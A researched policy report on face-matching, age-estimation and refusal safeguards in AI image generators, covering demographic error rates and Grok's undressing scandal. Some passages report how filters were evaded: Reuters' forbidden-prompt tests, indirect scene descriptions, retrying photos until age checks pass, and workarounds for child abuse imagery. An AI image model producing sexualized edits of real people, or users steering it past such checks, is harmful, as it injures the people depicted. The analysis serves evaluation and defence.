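Unlike face matchers, deepfake detectors judge whether a picture is fake without establishing who is in it. Of the NIST benchmarks that Grother listed, the closest to a deepfake test is one for software that detects morphs, which are portraits blended from two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Detectors that examine only one picture can work well on morphs from a program whose output they were trained on, but not on morphs made by methods not covered in their training. Detectors that can also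 compare the picture with a live photo of the traveller generalize better, because they can use identity information as well as traces left by the editing.

Deepfake detectors that examine one picture alone may well have the same weakness, and a detector trained mostly on fakes of light-skinned actresses could be less reliable for everyone else. This is only a plausible guess. The NIST benchmarks that Grother listed do not test general deepfake detection, so they provide no error rates for it by sex, age or region of birth.

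Researchers could measure both problems with one set of pictures. They would need volunteers from each of NIST's groups willing to let several generators edit their photos. They could then count, for each group, how many edited pictures a face matcher missed, how many it matched to the wrong person, and how many a detector classified as real.

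## What do unequal errors do to a likeness safeguard?

Face recognition software confuses two elderly Nigerian women far more often than two young Polish men. In a likeness safeguard, such a false match makes the software stop or flag a picture that it should have left alone. It does not let a fake through, so more false matches alone do not mean that the safeguard protects the women less. People lose protection when the software misses their faces, and the measured gaps between groups are much smaller for misses than for false matches.

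Uneven accuracy can still leave a group less protected, mostly because of the steps operators take to limit false matches. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. No company publishes an image generator's error rates by group, and none of the generator documents discussed earlier describes searching a face gallery. YouTube does search one but has given no accuracy figures. Any conclusion about likeness safeguards must therefore be inferred from tests on police, border and volunteer photos.

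### Who bears each error

Suppose an actress has enrolled with a video site that searches new uploads for her face. If the software misses a fake of her, the fake stays up and she doesn't know about it. If the software wrongly matches her to a mother's video of a birthday party, the mother is harmed more than the actress, who loses only the few seconds she needs to dismiss the video. The actress, a stranger to the mother, gets to watch the party as a suspected deepfake and could file a claim against it by mistake.

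Suppose an image generator checks uploaded photos against a gallery of people who have opted out. An elderly woman uploads her own wedding portrait and asks the generator to remove the scratches. Her face scores above the match threshold against a singer's in the gallery, so the generator refuses. It will probably refuse her next photo too, because her face triggered the match, and she may never learn why.

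Errors in police searches put different people at risk. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match directly affects the person in the custody photo, whom officers may come to suspect, rather than the unknown person police are trying to identify.

NIST separates uses of face recognition by how likely it is that the person in front of the camera is in the gallery. Nearly everyone at an aircraft gate is, but nearly nobody checked against a watchlist is, so the people harmed by a watchlist's false matches are bystanders. A likeness gallery resembles a watchlist, because most uploads show people who never enrolled. In NIST's example, a casino keeps a gallery of 500 known cheats, and the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. About one honest visitor in 2,000 then sets off an alarm, or five a day if 10,000 people visit. At the same false alarm rate, a generator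 that checked 100 million uploaded faces a week would wrongly stop about 50,000 of them.

### Why more false matches can mean fewer misses

A NIST diagram illustrates what happens when one algorithm applies a single threshold to two groups of people. Each group has its own curve, which plots the miss rate against the false alarm rate, and the threshold falls at a different point on each curve. As a result, one group gets fewer false alarms but more misses than the other.

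The twenty photo pairs in the earlier hypothetical example show how this happens. At a threshold of 0.60, the software rejected two of the ten same-person pairs and accepted one of the ten different-person pairs. Suppose it scores every pair from another group 0.08 higher. At the same threshold, it now rejects one same-person pair and accepts two different-person pairs, so this group has twice the false match rate and half the miss rate. For its members, a threshold of 0.60 is as lenient as 0.52 would be for everyone else.

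This pattern appeared at some settings in the NPL test of the British police's Cognitec software. At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had the most false alarms, but the software missed fewer of them than of White women. At 0.85, Black women still had the most false alarms (1.2%), and the software missed 2.0% of them, compared with 3.2% of White women. The differences in misses are small and could be due to chance, as could the differences in false alarms at 0.85. But the figures don't support the idea that Black women, the group with by far the most false alarms, would have been the least protected at those settings.

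If a likeness safeguard behaved in the same way, enrolled Black women would be at least as well protected from fakes as enrolled White women. But Black women who had not enrolled would more often have their own pictures blocked or sent to strangers. This over-blocking would be unfair to them, but a company would have to fix it differently from under-protection.

The pattern does not always hold, because the software may also be worse at telling members of one group apart. Their same-person and different-person scores then overlap more, and they can have more errors of both kinds, as American Indians did in NIST's 2019 mugshot tests. With the Cognitec software, Black women had more false alarms than White women at lenient thresholds and more misses at 0.90. In the laboratory's test of the replacement from IDEMIA, Black women had the most false alarms at a very lenient setting (9.1%), though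 the differences between the six groups of women and men could have been due to chance. At the strictest setting tested, the software missed 18.0% of Black women and 8.0% of White men.

### How a gallery multiplies false matches

The damage from false matches depends on how many people enrol and from which groups. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a formula for this. For someone in group *i* who is not in the gallery, the expected number of false matches in one search is

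$$\sum_j n_j \times \text{FMR}_{ij}$$

Here *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of people from group *j* in the gallery, and FMR<sub>ij</sub> is the false match rate between someone from group *i* and someone from group *j*. The formula adds up the chance of a false match with each person enrolled. When the total is well below 1, it is roughly the false alarm rate.

NIST gives an example in its slides, using illustrative rates. Two different people from group A are falsely matched in one of every 10 million comparisons, and two from group B in one of every 100,000. People from different groups never match. With 5,000 people from each group in the gallery, the formula gives the figures in the top row.

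| Enrolled from each group | False matches per search, A | False matches per search, B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0005 (1 search in 2,000) | 0.05 (about 1 search in 20) |
| 5 million | 0.5 | 50 |

With 5,000 people enrolled from each group, the safeguard is a minor nuisance to B and almost unnoticeable to A. With 5 million from each, nearly every search for an unenrolled member of B would return a false match, and the average search would return 50. To bring B back to false matches in one search in 20, the operator would need a false match rate of one in 100 million for that group, 1,000 times lower than before. The only immediate way to achieve that is to raise the threshold.

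A video site's gallery could grow this much if the site starts with a few thousand professional creators and then admits every adult, as YouTube has.

The gallery's size does not affect how many false alerts each enrolled person gets. If the site searches a million videos of unenrolled people from group B, each enrolled member of B can expect 10 false alerts, whether she is one of 5,000 or one of 5 million. An enrolled member of A can expect one false alert for every 10 million videos of strangers from A. A larger gallery does make it more likely that an uploader's video will be wrongly sent to someone, since each enrolled person adds another chance of a false match.

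The number of false alerts also depends on who uploads. NPL calculated whose custody photos would come up as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70, using a gallery with equal numbers from six groups of women and men. When the searches were also split equally among the groups, 37% of false matches were to Black women and 8% to White women. When the searches followed the makeup of the population of England and Wales, Black women's share fell to 15% and White women's rose to 33%. So on a British video site with such a gallery, an enrolled White woman might get about twice as many false alerts as an enrolled Black woman, because more of the videos would show White people. A Black woman who uploaded a video would still be more likely to have it flagged.

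Who is enrolled can even reverse which group gets more false alarms. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) describes experiments with software that had a false match rate almost four times as high between women as between men. The gap widened when galleries were mostly women, but men were at a disadvantage when a gallery was mostly men.

NIST's example is simpler than reality in two ways. People from different groups do sometimes falsely match, and NIST found noticeable numbers of false matches between males and females aged 20 or under. The formula also doesn't fit the significant minority of search algorithms that don't compare the new face with every template. An operator can find out which kind it has only by testing the actual system.

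### How a group can end up less protected

An operator with too many false alarms will usually raise the threshold, which is the most direct way for uneven accuracy to reduce protection. The threshold applies to everyone, so the people who lose protection may not be the people whose false alarms caused the change. With the Cognitec software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would remove the false alarms for Black women. It would also make the software miss 17% of Black men instead of 1%, although they already had hardly any false alarms. An enrolled Black man would lose much more protection than an enrolled Asian man, whose risk of a miss would stay at 1% or less.

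A company that adjusted its threshold according to complaints would tend to set it too high. A user whose photo the generator refuses sees the refusal and may cancel a subscription, while a person whose fake gets through often never finds out and might not be a customer at all. This is a guess based on who notices each error.

Poor photos can also raise misses for one group at any threshold, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. This could affect both the selfie a person enrols with and the photo somebody uses to make the fake. A poor enrolment photo is worse because it affects every later search for that person.

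AI editing may add another problem by changing the faces that the software has to match. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested three image editors on portraits. The editors lightened the skin in 72% to 75% of their edits of Indian and Black portraits, compared with 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White ones. They also changed the person's apparent race in up to 14% of edits of Indian portraits and about 1% of edits of White portraits. The study used a balanced set of test pictures, so the figures do not show how often such changes happen in ordinary use. An altered face might get a lower similarity score against the real person's template, in which case the software would miss more fakes of Indian and Black people. The study does not test this, and face recognition models may handle changes in skin tone better than changes in face shape.

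Low enrolment has a larger effect than any of these, because a search cannot find someone who isn't in the gallery. It is also easy to overlook. If 50 people from group B had enrolled in NIST's example instead of 5,000, an unenrolled person from group B would set off a false alarm in one search in 2,000, the same rate as for group A. A company that checked only its false alarms would conclude that it treated both groups equally, even though it protected 100 times as many people from group A.

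False matches might also do harm by filling an enrolled person's review queue. Someone who gets 200 wrong alerts a month may stop checking them, and a real fake would then do her as much harm as one the software missed. There is some evidence for this from police and government work. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners accepted more wrong faces and found fewer right ones.

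### What each remedy costs

NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest false alarm rate. It warns that operators often use the threshold a developer recommends, which the developer may have chosen using photos of a different mix of people. Under NIST's advice, no group would have a higher false alarm rate than the operator intended, but there would be more misses for everyone, including members of the group the advice is meant to help.

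After NPL reported the bias, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered British forces to raise the software's match threshold. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the change significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed it the following month, after forces objected that it gave them too few suspects. Many of the lost matches must have been wrong, but the figures don't show how many. A company running a likeness safeguard would probably face the opposite pressure, to return fewer matches, because its customers would want fewer refusals.

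An operator could instead give each group its own threshold. For each new upload, the software would then have to estimate the sex, age and ethnicity of the person shown, and it would sometimes be wrong. Many people would also object to a company sorting their photos by race, even for a good purpose. In measuring fairness, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows an international standard that recommends one threshold for all groups, and notes that fitting a threshold to each group makes software look fairer than it is.

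Score normalisation is a way to adjust for each face without sorting people into groups. The software compares the new face with a fixed set of other people's faces, called a cohort, and uses the results to judge whether a score is unusually high for that face. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) describes a test of one version, with a cohort of 600 faces of mixed origin. The software takes the new face's 100 highest scores against the cohort, and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then replaces each score *s* with

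$$s' = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two uploaded faces each score 0.60 against somebody in the gallery, and σ is 0.05 for both. One face resembles few people in the cohort, so its μ is 0.30 and its new score is 6. The other resembles many, so its μ is 0.45 and its new score is 3. With a threshold of 5, only the first face counts as a match. The method should work less well for people the cohort barely covers, and a mixed set of 600 faces is unlikely to include many Nigerian women over 65.

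Some commercial search algorithms also use the gallery itself to normalise scores, or arrange the templates in a structure that lets them search without comparing a face with every template. NIST notes that it may not be simple to delete someone from such a structure. That is a drawback for a likeness gallery, because people have to be able to withdraw.

A better algorithm would help without making anyone else worse off. On NPL's clear photos, the IDEMIA software made no errors for any group at a range of thresholds, so reducing one group's errors did not require increasing another's. A site that handles blurry clips of millions of people is unlikely to find such a range. Gaps between groups also persist across the field. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups remained in NIST's September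 results even though the leading algorithms had changed.

Developers could train on more faces from the groups whose members their software confuses, but they would need many photos of each of a great many people. If they took these from the web without asking, they would be using people's faces without consent, which is what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

Human review can catch false matches before they do harm, and the Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test relies on it. But people find it hard to reject the lookalikes that a large search turns up. Argueta and colleagues showed volunteers photo lineups of six men, in which the "suspect" was an innocent man whom software had picked as the closest match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photos. The larger the gallery, the more often the volunteers chose the innocent man, and the more confident they were in the choice.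 In an earlier study that they cite, professional examiners picked out the right person only about 70% of the time from the eight closest matches in a gallery of more than a million passport photos. Another study found that more accurate software made the examiners' task harder, because the wrong faces it returned looked more like the right one.

Review should work better on YouTube, where people usually check matches to their own faces. The actress knows her own face and whether she was at that birthday party. But the review takes her time and shows her a stranger's video. Review would not suit an image generator, because people expect a picture within seconds.

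Searching for fewer people reduces false matches without causing more misses. By NIST's formula, at the same threshold, a gallery of 5,000 people from each group gives a thousandth as many false matches per search as one of 5 million from each. This is a reason to search only for people who ask, instead of building a gallery from profile photos. But people who don't know about the tool, or don't trust the company with their face, then get no protection. If the company persuades more people from group B to enrol, it protects them, but the rest of group B will get more false alarms on their own pictures.

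Google's complaint form for Gemini goes furthest in this direction, since it compares one selfie with one picture the complainant has already found. With only one picture to compare, even the worst-off group gets few false matches. At group B's rate, software would wrongly accept about one in 100,000 complainants who were not the person in the picture.

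## Do face checks protect children?

Almost all children are private individuals, so a filter for celebrities recognizes very few of them. Tools that work from a registered or verified face exclude them too, since YouTube enrols only adults and Google limits its selfie complaint form for Gemini to adults. To protect a child before a generator makes a picture, software has to judge from the source picture alone that the person is young. It does this fairly well with small children but much worse with teenagers. The 1.2 million children in UNICEF's estimate of deepfake victims were all aged 12 to 17.

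### From a face to an age

Developers train an age estimator on photos of people whose ages they know. The trained model then estimates a person's age from one new photo of their face, which the operator can delete afterward.

Testers usually report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true age:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{a}_i - a_i|$$

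Here *â* is the estimate, *a* is the true age and *n* is the number of photos. Suppose the software estimates that one 16-year-old girl is 13 and another is 19. Both estimates are off by three years, so the MAE is 3. The first girl still counts as a child, but the second counts as an adult. For this reason, NIST's first report on age estimation in ten years, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), advises against using MAE to judge how well software enforces an age limit.

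Operators can allow for error by setting the cut-off above the legal age, just as a shop might ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are 18. With a cut-off of 25, the girl the software took for 19 would still count as a possible child, and the software would have to overestimate her age by at least nine years to let her through. A false positive is a minor whose estimated age is at or above the cut-off and who is therefore treated as an adult, while a false negative is an adult whose estimated age is below it.

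### How accurate the software is

NIST's 2024 report covered six algorithms and about 11 million photos from US visa, immigration, border and police files. On a set of visa photos that NIST had also used in 2014, the best mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 4.3 years to 3.1. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for people aged 30. For ages 13 to 16, the MAE ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*.

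Hanaoka and colleagues also worked out what each cut-off would cost. These are the results for an algorithm from Yoti, a British company that sells age checks:

| Cut-off | Minors who pass as adults | Adults judged too young |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 28 | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| 31 | 0.3% | 19.9% |

The minors are aged 13 to 17, with more weight on the older ones, and the adults are spread evenly from 18 to 71. The burden on adults falls mostly on the youngest, but the table gives only an average across all adult ages.

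Accuracy has improved since then. In 2024 the best algorithm judged 4.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over. By August 2025, when Hanaoka and colleagues updated the report to cover 33 algorithms, the best rate was 1.9%. In May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The margin of error on that figure is one percentage point, so the drop from 1.9% to 1.7% may be due to chance.

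No algorithm is best at everything. In mid-2025 Yoti had the lowest mean absolute error for ages 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Yet its newest algorithm in the August update judged 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over, compared with 0.9% for one from IDEMIA. Singal (2026) points out in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings also shift with image resolution and the cut-off. A company that chose its software by the lowest average error could easily choose the wrong one.

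The type of photo also affects accuracy. The results above for 17-year-olds come from portraits taken in immigration offices against a plain background. Border officers use webcams, and their photos often have poor lighting and turned heads, according to NIST's *bynn_000* (2026), a report card for one algorithm. These photos are more like the snapshots people upload to a generator. On border photos in 2024, even the best algorithm judged 13% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over.

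### Which children pass as adults

Older teenagers are much more likely to pass than younger ones. A 2024 algorithm from the American company ROC estimated that 2% of 14-year-olds and 10% of 17-year-olds were 25 or over.

Girls usually pass more often than boys. In the August 2025 update, they did so with 30 of the 33 algorithms at a cut-off of 25. Regula's algorithm, one of the most accurate, passed 1.2% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.3% of boys. Makeup may be part of the reason, but NIST did not measure its effect.

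Region of birth, which NIST again uses as a proxy for ethnicity, also makes a large difference. These are the shares of 17-year-olds whom four algorithms judged to be 25 or over in the 2024 report:

| Group | Incode | Yoti | Dermalog | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, East Africa | 11% | 18% | 13% | 39% |
| Girls, East Asia | 5% | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Girls, Eastern Europe | 7% | 19% | 31% | 12% |
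| Boys, East Africa | 2% | 2% | 10% | 76% |
| Boys, East Asia | 0.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 36% |
| Boys, Eastern Europe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4% | 6% |

Eastern European boys did best with all four algorithms, but the group that did worst varied. Eastern European girls did worst with Dermalog's algorithm. Only Neurotechnology's did worse with African boys than with African girls, and it judged 84% of boys born in West Africa to be 25 or over. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the margins of error reach five percentage points.

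Average errors follow a similar pattern. Among people aged 14 to 30, the slides *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) give the lowest mean absolute error as 1.8 years, for Eastern European men, and the highest as 3.3 years, for East African women. The gaps have since narrowed with some products. Biometric Update reports that Innovatrics and Cognitec had both reduced their errors for East African women by May 2026. By February 2026, ROC had achieved the lowest errors yet for people born in West Africa, though these were still 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

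These gaps reduce protection more directly than the gaps in face matching do. When face matching confuses two strangers, it usually blocks or flags an innocent picture. When age estimation adds nine years to a Kenyan girl's age, a rule meant for children no longer covers her. On this evidence, a generator that relied on one of these algorithms would protect girls less well than boys, and many African and Asian boys less well than European ones.

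No company described here has disclosed that its image generator uses any of these products or a numerical cut-off. In 2025 OpenAI's classifier sorted people in uploaded photos into realistic adults and realistic children. Such a classifier would not necessarily be more accurate than age estimation. Some developers gave NIST a separate function that only determined whether a person was over an age limit, and in 2024 it was no more accurate than estimating the person's age and comparing it with the limit.

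### What image generators promise

Companies that run image generators have stricter rules for pictures of children but seldom explain how their software decides who is a child. Google Cloud's filters for developers cover children as well as celebrities. OpenAI's 2025 rule against photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18 was one of the few that would specifically protect a child actor.

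OpenAI was most cautious with video. According to the *Sora 2 system card*, at launch OpenAI restricted uploads of any image showing a photorealistic person and set stringent moderation thresholds for content involving minors. When it later let users animate photos of friends and family, it applied stricter limits to photos that included "kids and young-looking persons". That wording makes the rule depend on how old somebody looks, so it covers a young-looking 22-year-old but misses a 16-year-old who could pass for 25.

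OpenAI used classifiers to help keep sexual content involving minors out of the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5. It also runs several sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but the system card does not list their results separately, and its sexual category does not distinguish adults from children.

Runway, which makes video and image generators, also filters its training data. Its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep out sexual content involving minors or adults. Excluding the adult content too makes sense, because a model that has learned to draw naked adults and clothed children might be able to combine them.

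OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that companies building apps on its models check pictures against lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and use classifiers from Thorn or Google to find new material. If a boy has just made a fake from a classmate's photo, only the second of the two could catch it, because the picture can't be on any list yet.

It is hard to establish how accurate these classifiers are. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* says that some developers train them on real abuse images, while others use stand-ins such as nudity and estimated age. The second kind can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. An engineer choosing a product typically can't find out which kind it is, how often it misses AI-made images, or how gender and skin tone affect its errors. A classifier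 that relies on age estimation could inherit the differences that NIST measured. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for the company's own CSAM image classifier, the kind of document Tech Policy Press wanted.

Even a very good CSAM classifier detects only images that are already abusive. An image generator may also need to determine whether the girl in an ordinary holiday photo is 15 or 20, before anyone uses the photo to make abusive images.

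### Teenagers who look adult, and drawings

Age-estimation algorithms can all overestimate the same person's age. NIST tested its six algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. All six overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and very few of the photos produced an underestimate. NIST doesn't know why. Kalina was an adult throughout, but if the same thing happens with some teenagers, a higher cut-off would help them less than the averages suggest.

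Age estimates for Kalina also changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day's photo to the next. In another test, glasses increased the error for four of the six algorithms. A user whose first photo of a girl is refused could therefore try others until one passes. A generator could counter this by keeping a record of recent refusals, or by treating repeated attempts with similar photos as a warning sign.

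NIST did not test drawings, and its results for photographs are weak evidence about them. A cartoon can have large eyes and a small chin whatever the age of the person it represents. Rules about photorealistic children may also not cover a sexualized cartoon of a girl, even if everyone at her school would recognize her. The best way to catch such a picture is to check the photograph of her that the user uploads, not the finished image. This check works for any style the user requests if it judges her age correctly. If the user describes her in words instead, there is no photo to check.

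### Refusing anyone who might be a child

A generator could refuse to edit a photo of anyone who might be under 18. The argument for this is that a child who appears in a sexual fake may suffer for years and could not have consented, while an adult who is wrongly refused only goes without an edited picture.

Suppose the chance that the person is a minor is *p*, the harm of wrongly allowing the edit is *H*, and the cost of wrongly refusing an adult is *C*. Refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

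$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If accepting a photo of a minor does 99 times as much harm as refusing a photo of an adult, the generator should refuse whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the person is a minor. It would then refuse most photos of people in their early twenties.

Face checks would wrongly block many young adults. At a cut-off of 25, the IDEMIA algorithm that let through the fewest 17-year-olds in August 2025 also classified 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds as too young. A shop can check the passport of a customer who looks too young, but the person in an uploaded photo is often not the user, so there may be nobody to show a passport and reverse the refusal.

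Wrongful refusals would also differ by sex. In May 2026, an algorithm from Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, according to Biometric Update. Software that overestimates women's ages will wrongly refuse fewer of them, but may let more girls through.

How far the argument applies depends on the edit. *H* is very large when someone asks to put a girl in lingerie and close to zero when her father asks to remove the scratches from a photo of her first day at school. A ban on every edit would stop families from making ordinary changes to their own pictures. A company could instead refuse sexual and revealing edits of any real person, as xAI's written policy now does. The software could then refuse the lingerie request without knowing the girl's age. It would still need to estimate her age for any edit that the company allows for adults but not for children, such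 as putting somebody in a swimsuit for a clothing advertisement. A high cut-off makes sense for those edits, because an adult wrongly refused would lose only that kind of edit.

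## What protects people whom no system recognizes?

Some safeguards can protect a dentist whom no celebrity filter recognizes and who has never enrolled her face. A generator can refuse to undress anyone, or refuse to depict real people at all. If a fake of her appears anyway, she can ask websites to block copies of it, and in some countries the law requires them to remove it.

### Refusing to undress anyone

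To refuse a sexual edit, software has to judge whether an uploaded photo shows a real person and whether the requested change would sexualize them. It can do both without knowing the person's name or matching their face against a gallery of known faces. OpenAI's filters stopped nearly all the sexual prompts in its own tests. Grok is a harder test because xAI added its check during a scandal and outsiders could observe the results.

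AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief following up Bouchaud's study, adds a second sample of Grok's pictures on X. The share showing someone in minimal attire fell from 53% at New Year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had installed some safeguards.

Other changes probably contributed to the fall. On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to virtually all. X announced its block on revealing edits of real people only on 14 January, as the second sample was ending. The craze may also have been fading, as Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal* had predicted. The fall therefore doesn't show how often the check stopped someone who asked for a revealing edit of a real person.

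Testers can measure refusals more directly by deliberately sending forbidden requests, and Grok did much worse than its competitors in Reuters' tests. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts after X had announced its limits. In the second batch, Reuters sent 43 prompts and got sexualized images from 29, or 67%. The rate was lower than in the first batch, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was random. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts.

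A safeguard can fail most of these tests even as sexualized pictures become much rarer on the site, because most users give up sooner than a reporter does. Comparing the Delft study's later figure of about 3% with the earlier 53% doesn't show how much rarer they became, because the 3% includes only sexualized pictures of real people, while the 53% includes pictures of anyone in minimal attire, real or not.

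Grok's check also seems to have covered some people better than others. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports a test by a journalist at The Verge, who uploaded photos of himself. Grok removed his clothes for free on its app, on its website and in its chat interface on X. TechSpot reports that The Verge also found that people in Britain could still use free accounts to undress pictures of real women, although X had promised to block such edits there. One journalist's tests can't give a failure rate for either sex, but a rule meant to cover every real person protects men only if its developers have also tested it on pictures of men.

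xAI's own site and app remained more permissive than Grok on X. Bouchaud told WIRED, as Matthews (2026) relates in The Washington Times, that he could still upload a photo to Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, and have the person put in a bikini. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. A member of staff at CIR put a childhood photo of themselves into a bikini on the website without giving any identification. A check on X did nothing for the dentist if the person with her photo simply opened another tab.

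By mid-2026 the picture was more mixed. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarizes a WIRED investigation in which researchers said that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced undressing edits of real people. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which is indirect but fairly convincing evidence that it had some effect. But among hundreds of public Grok.com links, WIRED found dozens of highly sexualized fakes, including some of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Users often got them by describing a scene indirectly instead of using explicit words.

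The women WIRED identified were well known, but ordinary women may have been targeted too. Grok keeps pictures private by default, and a journalist who sees a fake of an unknown woman can't tell whether she is a real person. xAI removed the material after WIRED asked about it, but that doesn't help people if no journalist finds the fakes of them.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner also examined the new safeguards and concluded that xAI had not shown that they worked. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, alleging that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026). xAI still publishes no failure rate for its check on undressing.

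CIR argues that the crudest abuse is easy to stop. More than half of the requests it collected contained repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone, so a filter could block those phrases with little effect on other users. But its analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child abuse images. The filter would therefore stop casual users, who were numerous at New Year, but would need constant updating to stop anyone else.

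X has since given users a setting that stops Grok from modifying photos they upload, described in Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. The attorneys general of 35 American states and territories had asked for such a control. Only the person who posts a photo can use the setting, so if the dentist's brother posts a photo of her, he decides whether Grok can modify it. The setting also can't stop someone from saving the picture and uploading it to another generator.

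### Edits that a nudity check misses

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, posted a photo of herself on X in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts asked Grok to sexualize it and that Grok posted the results beneath her photo. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarizes her complaint, filed on 18 November 2026 and not yet tested in court. Some of the pictures allegedly put her in bikinis and lingerie, others removed her hijab, and some had a racial slur written on her forehead.

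A good check on undressing should catch the lingerie, but it might well pass a picture of Al-Khatahtbeh in the same coat with her hair uncovered, because software that looks for bare skin would classify her as fully dressed. In her complaint, she argues that removing the hijab targeted her religious identity. AI Forensics points out more generally that legal definitions built around explicit content miss this kind of harm.

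Such requests were not unusual. RSN's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, which reprints a WIRED report, describes an account with more than 180,000 followers that asked Grok to take the hijabs off three women and dress them in revealing clothes. Some tools may remove hijabs without any hostile request. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley reports uploading photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image generators and headshot services, 22 of which replaced the hijab with invented hair. This is a short account of one person's test, but if it is right, a filter that looks for malicious wording would not catch these edits.

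Software could detect the removal of a head covering by comparing the photo with the result. It would refuse the edit, much as it would if the person had lost a shirt, and it would not need to know who she was. Deciding which coverings count is difficult. A rule against removing any headwear would stop a father from removing a woolly hat from a picture of his daughter. A narrower rule would require the software to recognize hijabs, turbans and other religious dress, and developers would have to test each kind.

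Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 treats a picture as intimate if it shows someone without religious or cultural attire that they consistently wear in public. The person depicted can explain this habit in a complaint, but a generator can't detect it from one photo.

An edit can humiliate someone without undressing them. Some requests in CIR's sample were for ethnic caricatures of men. Indicator describes Grok adding a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. A check on revealing clothes might stop that picture because of the bikini, but it would probably allow a swastika armband. It would also allow the picture of a teacher asleep beside a bottle. To catch all of these, a generator needs a model that can detect whether a picture is degrading, which is much harder than detecting how much of a body is visible.

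### Refusing to depict any real person

A ban on depicting real people would avoid these judgements. Civitai, the add-on sharing site, adopted one in May 2025 that covered celebrities and non-celebrities, and linked the decision to payment companies' demands and new laws. Until then, it had allowed models of real people but forbidden users to make sexual pictures with them, a rule it could not enforce once someone had downloaded a model.

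Civitai's ban removed a large supply of ready-made models, including the thousands of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. But it could not remove copies that users already had, which they could upload to other sites.

The ban helped celebrities more than private individuals, although it covered both. People shared few models of ordinary women in the first place, and moderators can't easily spot the ones that exist. A model labelled with an actress's name plainly depicts a real person, but if the label is "brunette, 30s", a moderator has to guess whether the woman is invented.

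Unrecognized people are easier to protect when a generator edits uploaded photos, because a photorealistic face in an upload usually belongs to a real person. A rule against uploading any such face, like the one Sora 2 had at launch, protects private individuals as fully as film stars, but it also stops people from restoring their grandparents' wedding portraits.

Text prompts are harder to police. Musk has defended letting Grok draw the naked upper bodies of "imaginary adult humans". But a user who describes his neighbour's hair, build and tattoos in detail may get a picture that her friends would recognize, and no check could tell that she is real. This gap is minor in practice because a photo produces a much better likeness with less effort.

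### Generators that check nothing

None of these refusals affects someone who runs an open model without its filters or pays a "nudify" service, a website or app that undresses people in photos. Indicator reports that such services make millions and reach millions of people. Their operators have no reason to refuse these requests, because they make money by fulfilling them.

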